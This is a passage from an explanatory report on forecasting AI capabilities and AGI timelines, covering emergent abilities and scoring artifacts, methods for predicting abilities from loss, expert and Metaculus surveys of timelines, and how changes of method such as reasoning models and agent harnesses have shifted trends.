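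With better training data, an ability can appear in a much smaller model than the table lists. Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, though it had a thirteenth of the parameters and was trained with less computation.

Some scientists reject this use of the word "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses the definition from the study of complex systems, where emergence means that a system reorganises itself so that its behaviour can be predicted from a shorter description. A sudden rise in a test score does not show that this has happened inside a model. For someone estimating dates, it is more useful to distinguish sudden changes from unpredictable ones. A sudden change can still be predictable, as when a thermometer shows that water is about to boil.

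### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of the jumps themselves by the way they scored answers. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, its success rate is p^L. For an answer of 10 tokens, that gives:

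| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Researchers see steady improvement when they count wrong tokens, but when they count only perfect answers, they see almost none and then a surge. A small test makes the surge look even more abrupt. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and so appearing to lack the ability completely.

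The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement in addition look less sudden, though still large. If a three-digit sum needs three correct tokens, success rates of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per token of under 22%, 43% and 93%.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many token changes it needed to be correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question is correct.

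Researchers can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly by changing how they measure it. A network that reads handwritten digits improves gradually as it grows, but it seems to acquire the ability all at once if it gets credit only for reading a whole set of digits correctly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the reported abilities were probably mirages, and it states that language models may have others that are truly emergent. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists were not convinced the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

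The argument works best for tasks with long exact answers, such as arithmetic or unscrambling a word, and less well where the model only has to pick an option. Wei and his colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit as an explanation and judged it incomplete, because performance also jumped on many classification tasks. Later researchers found that performance on MMLU stays flat and then rises sharply even when they score it by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which can change by very small amounts.

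There is also a practical objection, made briefly in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), that the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. The smooth curve underneath helps a forecaster only if she can extrapolate it very precisely, because small errors matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose she predicts that a model will get 99% of steps right and it gets 98%. On a task of 100 independent steps, it will succeed 13% of the time instead of the 37% she expected.

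Multiple-choice tests further complicate prediction. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five families of models. On one science benchmark, the probability of the right answer among all possible continuations was closely related to training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%.

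This is because the probabilities of the wrong answers change too. A small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it could have written. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it now fails the question because the wrong option is more probable. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Switching to a smoother score, as the 2023 paper had recommended, did not solve this problem.

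### Attempts to predict an ability in advance

One approach is to predict abilities from a model's loss instead of its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two broad exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, no model did better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which performance began to rise.

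It is striking that a single threshold fits four such different tests, and a forecaster could use it, because a scaling law shows roughly how much computation is needed to bring the loss down to 2.2. But Du and his colleagues could identify the threshold only after some models had passed below it, since the scores of models above 2.2 gave no sign of where improvement would begin. A threshold found by one developer is not much help to another either, because the value of the loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

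Snell and his colleagues at Berkeley tried to find the threshold before any model reached it. Their method depends on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models do the task, and the more examples they see, the weaker the model that can manage it. So the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Take small models that can only guess at the task.
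2. Fine-tune copies of them on different amounts of data, and record the loss at which each group starts to beat chance.
3. Fit a curve relating that loss to the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model will acquire the ability.

They fitted the curve using models of 3 billion parameters and checked it against models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, and many of the errors were much smaller. But 0.1 is a wide margin, because reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the computation, according to Kaplan and his colleagues' exponent.

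They then discarded their best small models to see how early the method would still work. The right-hand column converts the result to time, assuming, only for illustration, that developers quadruple the computation they use each year.

| What the researchers predicted | Computation ahead | Notice, at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
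| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 6 months |
| Abilities that smaller models already had, in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 | 1,000 times | 5 years |

Predictions from still weaker models failed, and on GSM8K one failure fell between two successes. The comparison in the last row matters most for timelines. Developers can extrapolate a long way once models have begun to improve at something, but before that they can foresee the improvement at most a year ahead.

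The researchers also tried a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero, even with 70 billion parameters. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 that large. The method also needs an already defined task with examples to train on, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

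*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models, because training a new series is expensive. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, but abilities tend to rise together, and a few underlying scores account for most of the differences between models. Ruan used those scores to show that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from smaller models. Simpler tests also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. These are the most encouraging results for forecasters, but they come from tasks that at least some existing models could do.

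### Where prediction stands in 2026

Two more years of work have improved the tools but have not settled whether new abilities can be foreseen. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, it was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the details of the experiment. Two studies that ran the same common-sense test used some of the same training data but set up the models and questions differently. Performance rose and then fell in one study, and followed a clean scaling law in the other.

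These were mostly small models by current standards, and the 39% depends on a fairly strict definition of "predictable". *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, a neural network that learns to extrapolate from the records of earlier training runs without assuming a particular curve shape. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-shaped curve. Predictions this accurate are useful for choosing training data, but a small average error can hide a large error on a task where accuracy jumps suddenly.

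There is more agreement about the link between loss and ability. In an October 2026 paper on small experiments, Lourie and his colleagues assume, based on earlier results, that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. They add that those abilities may still be hard to predict.

But the link holds only for pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan (2026) stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use loss to set common limits on their models. He wrote that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

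For example, Kaplan's figures include two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, with almost the same loss, about 0.904. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the scores of Anthropic's own models had been rising by about 15.5 points a year before late 2025. At that rate, the two models are about a year of progress apart, even though they are almost the same on Pachocki's measure.

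Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download. He estimated that when the underlying model's loss is held constant, reasoning models still improve 52% as fast as the best open models do overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, forecasts of abilities based on loss alone miss about half of what drives them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation, because later training brings out abilities that pretraining had left hidden.

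Even averages over many benchmarks can jump suddenly. Anthropic's models had followed a nearly straight line on its index until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. On the old trend, that gain would have taken about six months. One model is not enough to show that the trend had changed, but a forecaster who relied on the straight line would have expected that score about four months too late.

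### From a benchmark score to a date

Even if these problems disappeared and a forecaster knew exactly what every future model would score on every existing test, she would still have to decide which scores amount to general AI. With that knowledge, the ARC Prize Foundation would have known in advance when GPT-6 Astra would pass its test, but it would still have declined to call the model AGI.

A strict definition of general AI also works like an all-or-nothing scoring rule. If it requires 20 abilities, and each independently has a 95% chance of existing by 2030, the chance that all 20 exist by then is only 36%. If the definition requires any 18 of the 20, the chance is 92%. The two definitions sound almost alike, and the forecaster's opinion about each ability is the same in both cases. Real abilities tend to arrive together, which narrows the gap, but a few difficult ones can still delay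 the date by years. Under the strict definition, general AI could also seem to arrive suddenly, when the last missing ability appears after a long period of steady progress.

This limits how far a forecaster can rely on smooth averages. An average over hundreds of tasks is fairly predictable because the surprises partly cancel out. But if general AI means competence at virtually every mental task, its date depends on the slowest abilities, and today's models may show no trend in those to extrapolate. Forecasters therefore have two reasons to give a wider range of dates. A current failure is weak evidence that an ability is far off, as Word in Context showed, and the last abilities may not arrive when the overall trend suggests.

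Finally, people may not notice an ability when it first exists. Ganguli and his colleagues pointed out that a language model accepts input on any subject, so its developers may be unaware of most of its abilities even after training it. A company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game called AI Dungeon, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Similarly, GPT-3 dates from 2020, but researchers didn't report until 2022 that, with a better way of asking, it could work through reasoning problems step by step without seeing any worked examples.

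A model can thus have an ability months or years before anyone records it, and forecasters usually calibrate their trends on the recorded date. Evaluators can shorten the delay by fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task before its release, as Snell and his colleagues did with harmless tasks, but they have to think of the task first.

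## How surprising abilities changed opinion in the field

GPT-3 changed some specialists' minds about language models as soon as they tried it in 2020, but the field reacted much more slowly. In surveys of machine-learning researchers, the predicted date for human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023.

### Three researchers who changed their minds

Percy Liang was at first sceptical of large models. He had worked on semantic parsing, in which a program translates a sentence into an exact logical form, and on adversarial tests, which showed that models with good scores were broken "in a deep way". ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, impressed him by raising scores on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 changed his mind, he told Potts, because it could pick up a new task from examples in its prompt and was far more general than he had imagined.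 Its developers had only trained it to predict the next token, yet it could answer questions, summarise documents, translate and reformat dates. Liang said this made him "much more open-minded about the possibilities". About a year later he and his colleagues started their center at Stanford, which he said he would not have done for BERT.

GPT-3 changed what Liang thought the method could do and what he spent his time on, but he gave no date for general AI and kept many of his doubts about the method. In 2022 he still missed the logical grounding of his earlier work, and he was very pessimistic about ever guaranteeing that large models would be robust. Potts had a similar experience. He set out to break GPT-3 and found that it did formal logic like a "B+ student".

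Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, shortened his forecast. In May 2023 he left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Within days he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

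One of Hinton's reasons for changing his mind was that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had expected to take much longer. His other reasons were about how machines learn. Copies of a digital model can train on different data and then share everything they have learned by combining their parameters, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, through language. Hinton also noted that the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, but stored far more facts than any one person. He suspected that their training algorithm was better than whatever the brain uses.

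Digital models could share parameters long before PaLM, so Hinton could have made that argument for most of his career. PaLM's surprising ability seems to have made him take it seriously. In August 2025 he was still giving a range of 5 to 20 years, as he had in 2023, so his dates had in effect moved about two years later.

Bengio used to think that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he wrote that he would probably not have signed it a year earlier. He had not expected machines to converse well enough to pass for people so soon. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he now thought human-level AI could be a few years to a couple of decades away. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that 5 to 10 years was very plausible, but he wanted people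 to treat the matter as urgent in case it took only three.

LeCun saw the same models as his fellow prizewinners Hinton and Bengio, and still thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. So the abilities alone do not settle what a well-informed person should believe. Stories like Hinton's and Bengio's are also a biased sample, because researchers who tried GPT-4 and kept the same forecast have no change of mind to report to journalists.

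### What experts expected in 2012

Surveys include the people who did not change their minds. In the oldest one with a comparable question, from 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how long it would take machines to match adult human intelligence. 17% answered 20 years, 19% answered 50 and 25% more than 50. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. More than 80% split equally between "more than 50 years" and "never".

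Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint both results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey of 2012–13. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of about 550 people in four groups, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
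|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median for participants in the conferences on general AI, who made up 42% of the replies. The other groups all gave dates 8 to 10 years later. People who wanted to build general AI were the most willing to fill in the form, which probably made the overall median earlier than it would have been with a balanced sample.

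Few respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey foresaw how the next decade would go. The survey began in November 2012, weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. About 40% chose neural networks, fewer than the 48% who chose cognitive science, and 18% thought no method would ever achieve it.

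Experts surveyed in 2012 gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it the same chance by 2047. These dates are oddly close, given that large language models were invented in between. But the later question was stricter, since it required machines to do every task and not just most professions, so opinion changed somewhat more than the dates suggest.

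### Language researchers just before ChatGPT

Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in language technology in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 respondents, 327 had recently published at least two papers with the field's main professional association. The survey asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree, but it did not ask for dates.

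About 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods, with the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. These answers are compatible, since the recent work could be a significant step even if solving those problems may also require new methods.

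Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree about scaling, almost three times the true share. Believers in scaling may have been unusually vocal, or their results may have been unusually visible. Either way, a researcher in 2022 who adjusted her opinion towards that of her field would have been relying on a mistaken idea of what her colleagues believed.

### From 2060 to 2047

The longest series of comparable surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It writes to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues and asks nearly the same questions each time. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance.

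| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task (high-level machine intelligence) | Machines can do every occupation (full automation of labour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a preliminary report on that year's survey, put the wait for high-level machine intelligence at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016. Because six years had passed between the surveys, the predicted date moved only about two years earlier, although GPT-3 and every model in the previous section's table of emergent abilities had come out in the meantime. The predicted date for full automation of labour moved a quarter of a century later.

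AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). By then researchers had used ChatGPT and GPT-4, and all the dates came forward. In years, the changes look wildly uneven, but as a share of the remaining wait they are rather similar:

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
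| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

Researchers seem to have kept the same picture of the future but shortened all three forecasts by somewhat more than a third. If they had changed their forecasts because particular obstacles had been overcome, the three would probably have changed by more varied proportions.

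Forecasts for specific abilities moved less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. On average the expected date came forward by one year, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. This was smaller than the 13-year shift partly because a task that is only a few years away cannot come forward by 13. But the proportional change was probably smaller too. For example, if a task was 8 years away in 2022 and its date came forward by one year, it was 6 years away in 2023, a reduction of 25%.

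AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title indicates that researchers' expectations were still moving earlier. Their answers were about two years old by the time they were published, a serious delay in a field where forecasters now revise their dates every few months.

### How wording changes the answer

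In 2023, asking respondents for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence, though the format ought not to matter. Those who supplied years put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so their combined estimate of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

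The effect of the wording is therefore larger than the 13-year shift. But the wording does not explain the shift, because AI Impacts also used both versions in 2022, and even the later of the two 2023 answers implied a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast. The surveys are much better evidence that forecasts have moved earlier than they are for any particular date.

The 69 years between "every task" and "every occupation" are harder to dismiss as an accident, because a gap of more than 60 years appeared in all three surveys. People may have read the occupation question as being about adoption. But the two sets of questions also differed in other ways:

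- Only the people who answered about tasks received the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The people who answered about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one.
- They then had to name a job that would be among the last to go, so they had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all jobs.
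- They may also have thought more about physical work.

Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" work as among the last kinds of job to be automated. Most of them were computer scientists, who know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs.

The answers also conflict in a more basic way. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics within 27 years, but an even chance of doing every task within only 24. Solving those problems is one of the tasks, so AI could not do every task before it could solve them. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because only about 250 people answered each question about a specific task. In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), Mowshowitz called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

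### One date from many opinions

The figure of 2047 comes from combining the respondents' answers into one curve, and is not an answer that a typical respondent wrote down. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgement.

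Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them to estimate the probabilities for all other years. This is fairly safe for dates between the three points. But the 2116 date for full automation of labour was 93 years away, and people who supplied probabilities usually did so only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For these respondents, the estimates beyond 50 years depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

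How opinions are combined can matter even more, as the 2012 survey shows. Müller and Bostrom report a median 50% date of 2040 but a mean of 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean far into the future. These figures leave out the 4% of respondents who ticked "never" for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, 16.5% ticked "never".

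AI Impacts averages people's probabilities for each year instead, which limits how much one extreme answer can do. The result still differs from the typical opinion. Here are three invented researchers:

| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Carl | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 24% | 45% | 75% |

Ben is the median researcher, and his 50% date is 2050. Carl's forecast moves the average's 50% date several years later, and Ana's raises the average chance of an early arrival above Ben's. Averaging therefore makes the combined forecast broader than the median researcher's, which affects how to read the 2023 survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That figure could mean that everyone gave 10%, or that a fifth of the researchers gave 50% and the rest gave 0%.

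Small technical choices also affect the results. AI Impacts first published the forecast date from its 2022 survey as 2059, then corrected it to 2060 after cleaning the data and changing some code. In 2023, researchers disagreed as widely as ever. The band of uncertainty around the combined curve narrowed only because the larger sample let AI Impacts measure the average more precisely.

Differences between the researchers who replied and those who didn't could also bias the forecast date. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that many respondents received $50, and that hardly anyone who started the survey dropped out. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence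 11 years earlier than the others, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace wants people to treat the results as rough estimates and sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable.

### Fifty years to five on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and revise their forecasts at any time. In 2020, its users predicted on average that AGI was about 50 years away. Four years later, they predicted it was about five years away, as Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2025. That 90% drop is far larger than in any survey of researchers.

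Some of the difference comes from the definitions. The main Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, score very well on the MMLU exam, solve interview-style programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. These tests are hard, especially the car, but the list is fixed, so forecasters can see that less remains to be done each time a model comes close to passing one. High-level machine intelligence has no such list, and a researcher can always think of another task.

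Metaculus users also differ from machine-learning researchers. They choose to take part, and people who find AGI exciting or alarming are more likely to do so. They can also see the community's forecast, so they may follow each other. But they earn points for accuracy and regularly think about probabilities, which most machine-learning researchers do not. Sarma and colleagues find a similar pattern more generally, with central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power falling in the 2030s. That is at least seven years earlier than the researchers' 2047, though the researchers answered in 2023 and the markets have had time to react to AI models released since then.

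The site records forecasts continuously, so readers can compare them with events. Part of the fall came in the spring of 2022, soon after Google announced PaLM and months before ChatGPT. So at least some people who followed the field closely reacted to research results before there was a popular product to try.

### What moved opinion?

Liang is the clearest example of an ability changing someone's mind. He can name the ability, and he changed his view in 2020, before language models were famous and before prominent scientists were warning about them. Hinton is a less clear example because his reasons included both a surprising ability and a general argument about digital learning.

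Particular abilities do not explain the survey results nearly as well. If they were enough, GPT-3 and PaLM should have moved the predicted date by 2022. GPT-4 was a much better model, and that may fully explain the later shift. But ChatGPT had also made a capable model available to every researcher, including the many who work on other things and had only read about GPT-3. Having a machine fix one's own code is a different experience from reading a table of benchmark scores. Because GPT-4 was both more capable and a popular product, the surveys cannot separate the effect of its new abilities from the effect of using it firsthand.

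A change in who was surveyed is a less likely explanation for the 2023 shift. AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion. The population of researchers does change over longer periods. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so they were probably not working in it at the time of the 2016 survey. Some of the movement since 2016 must come from new people entering the field rather than from people changing their minds.

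Researchers may also have shortened their forecasts because other researchers did. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and Bengio's testimony all came in the seven months before the October 2023 survey. The long waits researchers forecast all shortened roughly equally, which would fit a general change of mood. It would fit equally well if researchers saw several things arrive sooner than they expected and sensibly inferred that they had been underestimating the pace of everything.

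Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, and 44% said "not much" while only 10% said "a lot". Their predicted dates varied so widely that many of them must have been further from their colleagues than they realised. The language researchers of 2022 also badly misjudged their colleagues' views, so if opinions do spread from one researcher to another, they can spread inaccurately.

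Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI research itself, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But they disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers may have seen stronger models than the public had. They may also have joined their companies because they already expected rapid progress, or absorbed their colleagues' views. A sample of 25 is too small to tell these explanations apart.

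To find out what changes researchers' minds, a survey would have to question the same people repeatedly and ask for their reasons each time. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its results can show that the average changed but not who changed their mind or why. The AI Futures Project comes closer, though with only a handful of forecasters. When Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward in November 2026, anyone could compare the new forecasts with those published in August and read why they had changed. The forecasters attributed the change to an outside estimate of how fast one company was improving its models, not to a surprising new ability.

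## Whether trends survive a change of method

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI assumes that developers will keep using the same methods, or that new methods will continue the trend. AI has had about five dominant methods, and each change proved someone's forecast wrong.

### From written rules to agents

In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote the rules by hand, often after interviewing doctors or engineers about how they made decisions. Deep learning took over after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. It uses large neural networks that learn from examples, which people at first had to label. With GPT-3 in 2020, developers turned to pretraining at scale, which needs only raw text. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and learns to work through them at length before it answers, which takes much more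 computation per answer. Agents combine a model like this with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work for hours.

| Method | Dominant from | What people measured to follow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 1970s | Number of rules |
| Deep learning | 2012 | Errors on labelled collections such as ImageNet |
| Pretraining at scale | 2020 | Training computation and loss |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | Scores on hard problems, and the computation used to answer them |
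| Agents | 2025 | Length of task completed |

A new method can change the speed of a trend. Before about 2010, the computation used to train the largest models doubled roughly every 20 months, as chips improved. Extending that trend for a decade gives a 64-fold increase. According to Sarma and colleagues, training computation has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which comes to at least a millionfold in ten years. Deep learning gave companies a reason to buy far more chips, because larger networks kept performing better. The chips themselves did not start improving that much faster.

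A trend can also stop before its replacement is ready. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the expert-system boom, was a collection of hand-written common-sense knowledge that received roughly $500 million over a decade. It grew every year but never led to general intelligence, and deep learning did not become dominant until more than 20 years after the boom ended.

A new method can also make forecasters measure the wrong thing. In December 2024 OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed by François Chollet. Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (quoted in Willison, 2024). A graph of scores against training computation would not show this difference in computation, because the extra was used to answer the puzzles, after training.

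For agents, the right unit to track is the model together with its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness that Nvidia built. A forecaster who extrapolates from models alone will miss gains like these, which can come within weeks and need no new training.

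Finally, a new method can remove an obstacle that seemed likely to last for decades. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At that rate, models would have needed another 64 years to reach 85%. Seven months after GPT-4o, OpenAI announced o3, which passed that mark. Chollet, who had doubted that language models could do this, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". The comparison slightly overstates o3's improvement, because OpenAI had trained it on the contest's public practice puzzles. But earlier models had also been able to learn from those puzzles, and it had helped them very little.

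### A forecast built on training computation

The most influential forecast based on a single paradigm is Ajeya Cotra's, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked how much computation would be needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

Cotra estimated the amount of computation from several biological reference points. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. Training GPT-3 had already taken about a third of the lower figure without producing anything transformative, so she put most of her weight on estimates in between.

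The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Developers would need 24 years to get from one to the other if the computation available for training grew fivefold a year, and 56 years if it only doubled each year. This is why Sarma and colleagues call such models extremely sensitive to their inputs. They add that nobody has shown that an AI model trained with as much computation as a brain uses would be as capable as a person. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, argued in 2021 that the model was better for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

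In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that developers might build it by training models mostly on short tasks, which need much less computation. She had also seen deep learning continue to improve without hitting a serious obstacle. Later analysts who put newer figures into similar forecasting models got central estimates of around 2030.

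The forecast moved by ten years while the paradigm stayed the same, and a change of paradigm would make the date even harder to predict. Cotra's model represents a better method as a reduction in the computation that developers need. A tenfold reduction brings the date forward by 1.4 years if computation grows fivefold a year, or by 3.3 years if it doubles each year. The model can therefore account for a new method once somebody has estimated the reduction, but it cannot predict when one will appear. It would also give a misleading date if progress came to depend on something other than computation, such as experience in the real world. Ege Erdil raised this kind of doubt about Cotra's approach in 2023.

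### Faster progress after 2024

Two widely used measures of AI progress began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, doubled about every seven months from 2019, then about every four months from 2024. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Todd describes as a combination of 37 benchmarks, also began to rise almost twice as fast in early 2024. He notes the irony that many people were saying at the time that progress from pretraining had stalled.

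A small change in the doubling time soon has a large effect. Suppose a forecaster in early 2024 started from a horizon of one hour and extended the older trend. She would predict a horizon of 11 hours two years later. If the doubling time were actually four months, the horizon would be 64 hours.

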